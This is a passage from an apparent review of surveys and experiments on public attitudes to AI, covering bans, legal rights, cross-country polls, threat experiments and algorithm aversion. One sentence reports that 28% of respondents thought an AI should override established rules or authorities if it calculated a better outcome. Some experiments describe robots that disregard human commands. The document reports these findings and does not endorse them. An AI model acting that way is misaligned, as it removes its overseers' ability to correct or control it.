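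These answers still matter because voters often decide on things they know little about, and a campaign for a ban would begin with the same first reactions that pollsters record. The opposing campaign would try to change those reactions, perhaps by pointing to medical treatments that a ban would delay. The polls show that opponents of AI rivals would start well ahead, but they are much weaker evidence of who would lead after six months of advertising.

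### Who answers

Poll results also depend on where pollsters find respondents. In 2024 the AIMS team put its questions to 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other commercial panels, and to 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. For the Prolific group, the team chose the site's "Representative Sample" option, which matches the sample to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The two groups still gave significantly different answers to 82% of the questions. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the first group and 57% in the Prolific group.

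People on Prolific were more liberal, more educated, less religious and more familiar with AI. About 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group. Pauketat and colleagues found that giving more weight to Prolific users who resemble the general public wouldn't work well as a correction. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI, so the groups must also have differed in some way that nobody had measured.

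The team treats the Ipsos group as the better guide to the public, and it did match the census more closely. But it also came from online panels, so the comparison mainly shows that two ways of recruiting people online can give results nine points apart. The Blue Rose poll deserves similar caution because the firm surveys people through online panels, according to an earlier presentation (Blue Rose Research, 2026). With a nine-point error, the 72% who oppose legal rights would still be a clear majority, but the 59% who reject a world run by superintelligent AI could fall to about half.

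### Whether people keep their opinions

A national average can stay steady even when many people change their minds, if they move in opposite directions. AIMS can't detect this because it surveys different people each time, but 1,241 people answered both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys. For each question, Annenberg calculated the correlation between their spring and summer answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the spring answers perfectly predicted the summer answers, and 0 would mean that they didn't help predict them at all.

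The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people said they had used AI in the past month. So people's opinions on AI's impact are about as stable as their reports of using it. These opinions are real, though many are loosely held. The survey had no questions about legal rights or final authority for AI, and opinions on those are probably less stable, since few people have ever had to decide about either.

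Opinion moved fastest on the most concrete question, which was about new data centres in people's own area. Opposition rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, with increases of 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. People who answered both times shifted by just as much, so changes in who took part can't explain the rise. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell slightly, but that could easily be chance.

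A data centre competes with its neighbours for land, water and electricity, and residents can object to it at a planning meeting. Resistance apparently grew where people could see what AI would take from them and had some way to stop it, even though they thought no worse of AI in general. This is what the refusal view predicts. But opposition grew by 12 points in only four months, so it might also shrink quickly, for example if the developer offered the town cheaper electricity.

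## How opinion differs between countries

People in much of Asia and Latin America think far better of AI than Americans do. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran in 30 countries in spring 2025, in which an average of 59% of people said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Southeast Asians were among the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans were mostly less so. Ipsos (2026) repeated the survey a year later in 32 countries, and the average was 55%. Opinion had worsened in 17 of the 28 countries in both surveys. In Germany the figure fell from 49% to 37%, erasing a 12-point rise since 2022.

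The table's figures for trust in government are for 2025 and come from the AI Index. The rest come from the 2026 Ipsos survey.

| Country | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | Trust own government to regulate AI | AI will improve the country's economy | AI is likely to replace my job within five years | Comfortable with AI screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | no figure | 77% | 52% | 76% |
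| India | 80% | 65% | 65% | 58% | 76% |
| Indonesia | 77% | 76% | 38% | 56% | 68% |
| Thailand | 74% | 70% | 41% | 64% | 63% |
| Singapore | 68% | 81% | 39% | 45% | 55% |
| South Korea | 67% | 46% | 39% | 40% | 48% |
| Mexico | 66% | 67% | 34% | 35% | 59% |
| Spain | 54% | 55% | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| Japan | 50% | 32% | 24% | 36% | 46% |
| Poland | 47% | 61% | 27% | 20% | 32% |
| Britain | 38% | 39% | 18% | 22% | 31% |
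| United States | 38% | 31% | 24% | 25% | 38% |
| Germany | 37% | 49% | 21% | 16% | 24% |
| Canada | 34% | 40% | 14% | 20% | 26% |

People tend to like AI more in countries where they trust their government to regulate it. Across the 28 countries with data on both for 2025, the correlation is about 0.79. South Korea and Poland are exceptions. South Koreans are keen on AI but don't much trust their government to regulate it, while Poles trust their government to regulate AI but aren't very keen on it. The United States had the lowest trust of any country surveyed, although 44% of Americans in a Pew survey said the government could regulate AI "effectively".

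Some of the gap between countries may come from agreement bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. In India, 67% agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 63% agreed that they trust AI tools and so don't check their work. At least 30% must have agreed with both, even though the statements seem to contradict each other. But agreement bias can't explain the whole gap, because only 40% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products made them nervous, compared with 64% of Americans.

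Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach young, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI warns of this in a University of Melbourne survey of employees in 47 countries, which found a similar pattern of trust in AI. But the differences between countries in that survey remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education.

### Surveys that ask about power

People can like AI products and still not want AI to have power over anyone. The last column of the table comes closer to measuring acceptance of that power, because a system that screens job applicants affects other people's lives. In most of these countries, fewer people accept this use than think well of AI products, but the countries rank in much the same order on both questions.

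The best-known question about political power comes from *European Tech Insights 2021*, a survey by Spain's IE University. It asked people how they would feel about cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving the seats to an algorithm that would use respondents' data to "maximise your interests". In the nine European countries, 51% were in favour on average. Support was 66% in Spain, 59% in Italy and 56% in Estonia, but only 31% in Britain. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against.

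These results are weaker than they look. The survey's summary describes people as willing to replace their parliamentarians, but the question was about only some of the seats. The published answers include no "don't know", although 41% of Europeans chose that answer when the same survey asked whether Europe should side with the United States or China. According to NBC Washington, the sample was 2,769 people in 11 countries. That is about 250 per country, which gives each country's results a margin of error of roughly six points. The question was also hypothetical when it was asked in 2021, four years before Albania's government appointed an AI minister.

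IE's later surveys are hard to compare with this one because the results it publicised are about other things. In 2024, 34% of Europeans aged 18 to 34 said they would trust an AI app to vote for them, according to India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* reports that 90% of Europeans preferred a human boss to a flawless AI. The word "flawless" rules out the usual worry that the AI would make mistakes, so most of these people apparently want a human in charge even if the human is worse at the job.

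The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI, runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. In 2026 it asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Few wanted to hand the decision over, whether to an AI (3.7%) or to another human (8.4%). The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was to make the decision themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Most said that AI should never set the rules everyone lives under (65.8%) or a criminal sentence (70.6%), even if it decided more accurately than people.

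This is some of the best evidence for the argument from self-rule, although respondents may not have fully accepted that the AI was more accurate. However, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the 2025 surveys, reports that 28% thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

### Chatbots and politicians

The most widely quoted result from Global Dialogues seems to contradict this. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. If that is right, the share who trusted chatbots more than elected officials could be higher or lower than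 58%. The Collective Intelligence Project's review of the year uses the 58% for a third claim, that AI could make better decisions than local representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37% for a very similar statement, and the 2026 survey found 36.6%, so about 37% is probably the correct figure for that claim.

A more conventional poll supports the ranking but not the high level of trust. In September 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked people in 31 countries how trustworthy they found various groups. On average, 23% said AI chatbots were trustworthy, and 13% said politicians were. The nine countries where a majority found chatbots untrustworthy were all European or English-speaking. Global Dialogues may have found more trust partly because it recruits through Prolific, whose American users are friendlier to AI than the general public, and because 67% of its 2026 participants were under 35.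 It also asked about people's own chatbots, which they had presumably chosen because they liked them.

People can trust a chatbot more than a politician without wanting it to do the politician's job. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that almost 40% of participants thought an AI would weigh their interests more fairly in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31% preferred a person. Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre on minds and ethics at New York University, suggested that chatbots seem patient and neutral, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested.

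### What British people expect

YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain in December 2023 how people and advanced AI would treat each other. A small majority (53%) said people had a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat a human-level AI well. But 50% expected people to treat an AI that could think or feel like a human badly, and only 15% expected people to treat it well. Forty-two percent expected a superintelligent AI to treat people badly, and 15% expected it to treat them well.

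This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to negotiate a deal like Salib and Goldstein's, which depends on trust. But the poll is three years old, and respondents could have taken bad treatment to mean anything from rudeness to war.

YouGov put these questions only to people in Britain, so the results don't show whether people in other countries are more hopeful. There seem to be no comparable figures across countries on whether AI systems should own property, make contracts or sue, so it is unclear whether American opposition to legal rights for AI is typical. The question about parliamentary seats predates ChatGPT, and Global Dialogues doesn't try to give precise results for individual countries. Opinion in Africa and the Middle East is especially hard to judge. The 2026 Ipsos survey included no Arab country and only one African country, South Africa. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI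 and Human Development* (2025) covers countries with 63% of the world's population, but it was designed to find out how people see AI's effects on their lives.

### Distrust of the people in charge

People may support AI rulers because they are fed up with human ones. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) reported an early version of this finding. The director of the centre that ran the survey said it was probably related to growing mistrust of politicians, according to TechCentral. The 2021 survey gives this explanation some support. In that survey, 51% of Europeans would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but only about 30% would rather have an AI than a human decide on their own welfare payments. If they simply thought AI made better decisions, the second figure should have been at least as high. Europeans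 also chose ending corruption as the most important step towards restoring their belief in democracy.

Comparisons between countries point the other way. Britain and the United States were the most opposed to AI legislators in 2021, and they are among the countries with the least trust in their government to regulate AI. Spaniards were the most supportive Europeans, and more than half of them trust their government to regulate AI. This is only suggestive, because the two surveys are four years apart and few countries are in both. Distrust could plausibly raise or lower support for AI legislators. A voter who thinks politicians are corrupt may want a machine to replace them, or may oppose the machine because they expect the same politicians to choose and instruct it.

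Patterns across countries may not hold across individuals. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans, found that people who trusted companies and public bodies to manage AI responsibly were not noticeably more likely to support developing it. So raising trust in regulators might do little to change individuals' views, even though countries with higher trust are more favourable to AI overall.

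### Economic hopes and fear for jobs

Expected economic gain fits the differences between countries better. In the 2026 Ipsos data, countries where more people expect AI to improve the national economy also tend to have more people who think it has more benefits than drawbacks, with a correlation of about 0.87 across the 32 countries. Ipsos suggests that the division is between countries that want to protect their present position and countries that want to change it, and that people in the second group see AI as a shortcut. This resembles the argument from rank, since those already near the top have more to lose.

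Within countries, however, people with higher incomes are the least nervous about AI and the most positive. So far, that counts against the prediction that AI rivals would anger managers and professionals more than the poor. The correlation between economic hopes and positive views of AI also doesn't show that the hopes cause the views, because people who like AI for some other reason may expect it to help the economy too.

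People tend to view AI more favourably in countries where more of them expect it to replace their own job within five years, with a correlation of about 0.90. In Thailand, 64% expect this and 74% think AI does more good than harm, while in Germany the figures are 16% and 37%. This suggests that fear of losing work does not explain why opposition is stronger in some countries than in others. People who use AI a lot at work may be both more impressed by it and more aware of what it could replace. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80% of employees in India and China used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America.

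Few of these people have lost their jobs to AI, and their opinions could change quickly if they did. Thais may also expect to find other work, which would make being replaced less frightening. In the United States and Canada, about two-thirds of people expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but only 25% of Americans and 20% of Canadians think it is likely to replace their own job. Their hostility seems to come more from what they expect AI to do to their country than from any threat to their own pay.

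### Religion and culture

A popular explanation is that East Asians accept robots more easily because Shinto and some forms of Buddhism allow objects to have a spirit, while Christianity draws a sharper line between people and things. Some figures in the 2021 IE survey fit this explanation, such as the 56% of Chinese respondents who would rather order food from a robot than from a human, compared with 20% of Europeans.

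But Japan, the usual example, doesn't fit well. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 47% of Japanese people said AI products excited them, the same share as in Spain, Italy and Chile, compared with 74% in South Korea and 83% in China. Only 24% of Japanese people expected AI to help their economy. But just 31% said it made them nervous, one of the lowest shares in the survey. So Japanese culture may make AI less frightening without making people want more of it. In a separate Ipsos survey reported in the AI Index, very few Japanese respondents were extremely excited about AI companions, and 18% didn't know what they thought, the highest share of any country.

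The enthusiastic countries also differ in religion. Indonesia is mostly Muslim, India mostly Hindu, Thailand mostly Buddhist and Peru mostly Catholic. Familiarity with the technology may matter more than religion. In 2021, 78% of Estonians preferred a robot to a human for delivering a package, a higher share than in China. The delivery-robot company Starship does much of its engineering in Estonia. A fairer test of the religious explanation would compare Buddhists, Christians, Muslims and Hindus within Singapore, where they share a government and an economy.

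## What makes capable machines feel threatening

Surveys show that Germans are warier of AI than Thais are, but they reveal little about which features of AI make people wary. Experiments are better at this because researchers can change one feature of a machine and keep everything else the same. But most experiments are brief. Typically, a few hundred people, often Americans, read a page of text or watch a video online and answer questions a few minutes later. This can show whether a feature makes people more or less wary at first, but not how they would feel after working beside the machine for a year.

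Many of these experiments use intergroup threat theory, which Walter Stephan and other psychologists developed to explain hostility between human groups. People sort others into an ingroup ("us") and outgroups ("them"), and they turn against an outgroup when they see it as a threat, even if it isn't one. The distinction between realistic threats and identity threats comes from this theory. A mathematician might feel a realistic threat from AI because her university could stop hiring, and an identity threat because proving theorems no longer sets humans apart.

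*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) adapted questionnaires about ethnic and national groups to ask about robots. One statement about realistic threat was that robots are "causing more job losses for humans", and one about identity threat was that advances in robotics are "challenging the very essence of what it means to be human". The two kinds of threat had a correlation of 0.65, so people who felt one tended to feel the other. Opposition to robotics research correlated more strongly with realistic threat (0.45) than with identity threat (0.30). This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to win people over with payments or safety rules, which address realistic threats, although a correlation can't show that removing the threat would remove the opposition.

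### Machines that look human and do better than people

In the main experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 311 Americans each watched one of four videos made to look like a documentary. Two of the videos included an interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, built to look like its engineer. The other two had the same interview with Nao, which has a human shape but is obviously a robot. Viewers heard either that new robots like the one shown could outperform people at tasks such as tennis, weightlifting and chess, or only that they could do these tasks. The table shows the average ratings of threat, on a scale from 1 to 7, and of support for robotics research, on a scale from 1 to 10.

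| Video | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with people | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Nao that outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Nao, no comparison with people | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The researchers had expected superior ability to matter by itself, and it didn't. People who saw Nao felt no more threatened when they heard that it could beat them. Looking human made no clear difference by itself either. Only the combination raised both kinds of threat, and only the people who saw it agreed on average that robots threaten human identity. (All four groups leaned towards agreeing that robots threaten jobs and safety.)

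Yogeeswaran and colleagues offer two explanations. If an android outperforms people, neither looks nor ability distinguishes humans from machines, which would explain the identity threat. People may also assume that a robot like Nao is under human control, even if it plays chess well. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. It also used only two robots, which differ in other ways, and some viewers may have found the android repulsive.

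A little more evidence suggests that people dislike machines with powers that humans lack. Andrea Grundke's doctoral dissertation reports two online experiments, with 335 and 536 people, in which robots that could read human minds made people uneasy. People were less averse to robots that could read emotions, which humans can also do.

It is unclear how this applies to chatbots, which have no face but talk like people. If fluent conversation counts as looking human, today's AI systems already have the more threatening combination, and companies might make them more acceptable by making them sound more like software. Familiarity may help too. Yogeeswaran and colleagues mention earlier work in which people got used to an android's appearance after a few meetings, and a study in which workers came to think well of a partly humanlike robot they worked with.

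### Machines that choose for themselves

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested the explanation about control more directly. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Those told the robots were autonomous rated robots in general as a greater threat of both kinds, liked robots less and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain the extra opposition, but realistic threat often explained more of it.

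The autonomous robots were described as both acting independently and ignoring orders. A passenger may be happy for a driverless car to choose the route as long as it stops when she tells it to. If viewers reacted mainly to the disobedience, people might accept a very independent machine they could still overrule.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate autonomy from sentience, using examples that did not involve disobedience. Across four online experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, and decides to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a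 mistake and made it work overtime. This may have made Corion seem more like a mistreated colleague than a rival.

Even this harmless kind of autonomy made people rate AI in general as more harmful. In the first experiment, with 254 people, it raised ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This means that a randomly chosen person who had read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a randomly chosen person who had read about the other version about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The figure was about 57% in the third experiment, with 741 people, and 53% in the fourth, with 1,451. The effect went in the same direction each time, but it was smallest in the largest experiment, which is probably the best guide to its size.

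Sentience had a less consistent effect. It raised perceived harm in the second experiment, with 256 people, but not in the two larger experiments that followed. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only that Corion had feelings assumed that it also made its own choices. These people rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it had no feelings. In the later experiments, participants were told whether Corion was autonomous, which left less room for this assumption. The difference in results could also reflect changes in news about AI, since ChatGPT came out between the second and third experiments. If the first explanation is right, some of the fear of sentient AI recorded in polls is really fear of AI that pursues its own goals.

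Describing Corion as autonomous didn't change support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested this. People who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support bans, but reading a page about one assistant apparently didn't affect them enough to change their views on policy. The result was different for robots that could disregard commands, perhaps because those questions were about research, and it is easier to turn against a research programme than to decide that a technology should be illegal.

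Reading about the autonomous Corion also made people agree more strongly that AI systems deserve respect and that damaging them without their consent is wrong. Salib and Goldstein's proposal for a deal between people and AI systems concerns systems that plan ahead and have their own goals. People are likely to find such systems more threatening than obedient ones, but they may also be somewhat more willing to treat them fairly.

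### Whose side the machine is on

People judge others largely by whether they mean well and whether they can act on their intentions, which psychologists call warmth and competence. In research on human groups, people seem warm if their interests match ours and competent if they have high status. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine online studies, with 3,300 participants, that tested whether the same is true of AI. McKee worked at the AI company DeepMind.

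In one study, 154 people rated real AI systems on five-point scales. Systems that play games against people seemed about as competent as virtual assistants (3.65 versus 3.68) but less warm (2.66 versus 3.11). People saw more warmth in systems whose interests matched their own, and more competence in systems that seemed autonomous. Systems with higher status also seemed more competent, but this link was weaker. The researchers didn't vary status experimentally, and they acknowledge that it's unclear what status means for an AI system. The study therefore can't show whether people resent an AI system for gaining status they wanted.

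An AI rival gains something that people wanted, so they may see it as more like a chess opponent than an assistant. Its abilities could then make them less willing to accept it. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite research on human groups which found that economic worries increased prejudice against groups seen as highly competent.

Telling people that an AI system is on their side doesn't help much. In another of the studies by McKee and colleagues, 901 people read about imaginary systems, some of which were described as designed to find helping people rewarding. That description raised ratings of how far the system shared people's interests only from 3.15 to 3.31.

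Experience made a much bigger difference. In the final study, 1,040 people played two rounds of a game with AI systems the researchers had trained for it. In each round, both players received ten tokens, each worth a cent, and chose how many to give away. Every token given became five for the other player, so both ended the round with 50 tokens if they both gave everything, and with 10 if neither gave anything. But whatever the other player did, a player always did better by keeping a token, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma like Salib and Goldstein's.

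Some of the AI players were trained to give more weight to the human player's winnings than others were. This training accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's ratings of their AI partner's warmth after they had read a description of it, and about 31% after two rounds of play. People whose partner chose without prompting also rated it as more competent than did people who had to click a button before it would choose (3.68, compared with 3.36).

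People who thought their partner was warm gave it more tokens in the first round, whereas their opinion of its competence made no clear difference. In the second round, both opinions were linked to giving, but people were asked for them after the game, so their own generosity may have influenced their answers. Nobody could win more than $1.20, and McKee and colleagues measured warmth and cooperation, not threat. Still, the game is the best evidence here that people respond to what an AI system does for them. A company that wants its systems accepted would do better to let people benefit from them than to advertise the systems' good intentions.

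### Losing a job to a machine

People probably fear being replaced at work more than any other form of competition, and their reactions to it depend on whose job is at stake. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) found that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by machines, but would rather lose their own job to a machine. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of the participants preferred human replacements when they imagined watching a company replace its staff, but only 40% did when they imagined being on the staff.

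Employees are less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people, apparently because losing to a machine does less damage to self-worth. A clerk replaced by a younger clerk may wonder what the younger clerk has that she lacks, but she is less likely to compare herself with software. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), even losing a job to another person did less damage if that person relied on technology such as AI. Presumably people can then attribute the loss to the technology.

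However, the same people thought machines were a greater threat to their economic future. A clerk who loses her job to a colleague can look for another like it, but a machine that can do her job can probably do the next one too. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, concludes that people who lose work to machines need new skills more than help with their self-esteem.

This is some of the strongest evidence in the field. It comes from 11 studies with about 2,000 people in Europe and North America, and the pattern also held among people who had recently become unemployed. But most participants were imagining a job loss, and they did so in 2019, when no machine could yet write a good legal brief.

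If the finding still holds, it weakens the argument that people will refuse AI rivals to protect their rank, because it suggests that many people don't rank themselves against machines. That doesn't mean they will accept being replaced. Voters mostly decide about other people's jobs, where the preference for humans is strong. Workers at a firm that is automating may resist less. Fuchs thinks employee representatives could respond more weakly to automation than to outsourcing, which gives the work to other people.

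### Whether a common rival unites people

People who compete with one another sometimes join forces against an outsider. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) argue in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that AI has this effect. The differences between Christians and Muslims, for example, may seem smaller to someone who is thinking about robots, because both groups are human. If AI does unite people in this way, that would support the refusal view, since a divided public would find it easier to agree on restrictions.

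The six studies had 3,312 participants in total. In one, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking more and more jobs or that the robot workforce was a fad. Those who read that robots were taking jobs named slightly fewer groups that they wouldn't want as neighbours (0.38 on average, compared with 0.59). In another, 725 people imagined being the treasurer of a future community and shared out bonuses averaging $100. On average, Black members received $4.67 less than white members when all the members were human, and $1.29 less when some were robots.

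The effects were small, and some of the methods may have exaggerated them. In a third study, people rated immigrants and members of other outgroups as possible bosses, doctors or sons- and daughters-in-law. Ratings were almost eight points higher on a 100-point scale when participants also rated a robot for these roles, but the comparison with a robot might have made any human seem more acceptable. The last study did not ask for ratings of robots and still found a gain of about five points. However, participants were asked in the introduction to consider "how you might feel about other humans" if robots became more common, which nearly told them what the researchers hoped to find. The fifth study found no overall effect on prejudice, although people who wrote about robot workers did identify with more human groups.

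Most evidence from outside these experiments points the other way. Jackson and colleagues' own data from 37 countries showed that prejudice had grown more in those that had automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment had risen. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes 12 studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz of Northwestern University. Seven used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017, in which people who thought automation was bad for workers tended to have more negative views of immigrants, even after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and other worries about jobs. In the final study, participants decided whom a company should lay off. They chose a larger share of immigrants if the company was automating than if it was restructuring for other reasons.

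In *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) report eight studies in which people who felt threatened by robots were less willing to help others, mainly members of outgroups. They argue that a shared danger unites people only if there seems to be enough for everyone and everyone suffers alike. Robots meet neither condition, because they seem to reduce the number of jobs and they take some people's jobs long before others'. Robots can also weaken the groups they join. In *Sharing a work team with robots*, Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues (2020) found that people identify less with a work team that includes robots.

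Jackson and colleagues suggest that whether machines unite or divide people depends on how people think of the machines. Humanoid robots in a factory might look like a rival group and draw people together, while supermarket self-checkouts look like an economic change that leaves people competing for the remaining jobs. This explanation is plausible but untested. Most AI systems are software without bodies, so they may have more in common with the self-checkouts.

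The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows that political opponents can unite over AI, at least while few of their supporters have lost work to it. If unemployment rose sharply, the public could direct some of its anger at immigrants instead of AI companies. People would then feel threatened by machines without doing much to stop them, which fits the yielding view better than the refusal view.

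### Which conditions matter

None of these experiments varied how easily people could get rid of an AI system or who owned it, though both could matter a great deal. The closest evidence on getting rid of a system is how people reacted to robots that could disregard commands. On ownership, polls show that many Americans worry about technology companies gaining power, but they can't show how much less threatening the same system would seem under a different owner.

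Researchers could test both at once. Participants would read about a warehouse that replaces half its staff with an AI system. The owner would be a multinational company or the workers themselves, and the warehouse could cancel the system with a month's notice or would be tied to it permanently. Asking participants separately how much the system threatens jobs and how much it threatens human distinctiveness would show which kind of threat each change reduced.

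The table lists what the evidence supports. Nearly all of that evidence comes from brief online studies, and much of it is older than today's AI systems.

| Condition | Effect on people's reactions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | The AI seems warmer, and people cooperate with it more | Moderate. A large game with real but tiny payments, which didn't measure threat |
| Autonomy | More threat, but also more respect for the AI's abilities and more moral concern | Good for the direction, which four experiments agree on. The effect on threat is probably small |
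| Sentience | More moral concern, with little or no added threat | Moderate. One small experiment found added threat, and two larger ones didn't |
| Human likeness | More threat if the machine also outperforms people | Weak. One experiment with two robots |
| Role | Opponents seem colder than assistants. People mind losing their own job to a machine less than to a person, but prefer human replacements for others | Moderate for opponents. Good for job loss, though mostly from imagined cases |
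| Reversibility | Probably less threat if people can overrule the machine | Weak and indirect |
| Who owns the system | Unknown | Not tested in these experiments |

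## How people treat AI systems that already hold roles, audiences and money

Many Americans use AI even though they expect it to undermine people's sense of purpose. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports Elon University's May 2026 survey of 1,505 American adults. In the survey, 65% had used a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. But 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36% preferred the opposing statement that it will free them to find greater purpose. So at least 29% both used AI that week and expected it to undermine purpose. The 64% and 36% add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no neutral option, and some of the 64% may be only mildly worried.

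Rainie and Anderson found that 73% of users follow AI recommendations at least sometimes. About half (49%) said AI had played a role in managing a medical condition, and 29% said the same of a major financial decision. But 39% said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. More users thought AI had improved their critical thinking (42%) than thought it had made it worse (8%).

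People may not be contradicting themselves. The question about purpose was about everyone's future, whereas a person with a rash wants to know tonight whether to see a doctor. She can find the chatbot useful and still think a society full of chatbots will be worse.

### When people take a machine's advice

Psychologists have found that people avoid algorithms in some studies and prefer them in others. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, often their own, on tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster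 than in a person who made the same mistake.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a man in a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The researchers measured

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the photograph task, everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight given to the advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. A weight of 0.5 means moving halfway towards the advice, as when someone guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 75 kg.

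The two results are compatible because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes and were mostly comparing it with strangers. Their preference for the algorithm shrank when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people also trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective.

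Control may matter most in whether people accept AI rivals. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and his colleagues let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. About three-quarters of those who could make limited changes chose the model, compared with about a third of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. How much they could change made little difference. This supports the idea that people will accept machines they can overrule, but also suggests that a token right to overrule them may be enough. For example, a council might be happy to let an AI system run its bus network if it could still move a few stops.

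Experiments with language models show that an AI adviser can gain influence without gaining much status. Robert Böhm and colleagues (2023) gave people advice on personal and social problems and told some of them that an AI had written it. Those people rated the author as less competent than the others did, but they thought no worse of the advice and were no less willing to follow it.

People may also like delegating to AI for bad reasons. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead give a machine a general goal, ranging from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. Setting a goal let them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. Some managers and officials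 may welcome AI systems for the same reason, because it is easier to make an unpopular decision when a machine appears responsible for it.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

People can accept an AI partner and still treat it unfairly. In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with either a person or an AI system. Players trusted the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, but they cooperated less with it themselves. Many who expected a generous move from the AI took advantage of it, which was less common when the partner was a person.

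The threat experiments mostly measured how people feel about machines that might harm them, while these players expected the machine to be kind. Exploiting it is consistent with accepting AI at the first two degrees, as something to use. But it counts against the view that people and AI systems can reach a deal, because an AI system that learned from such games would have reason to doubt that people would keep their side. Not all players behaved this way. In a later comparison, Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese players treated AI partners about as well as human ones, while Americans took advantage of the AI more.

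### An AI minister and AI candidates

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a chatbot called Diella to his cabinet and promised it would help keep corruption out of public contracts. When he presented Diella to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

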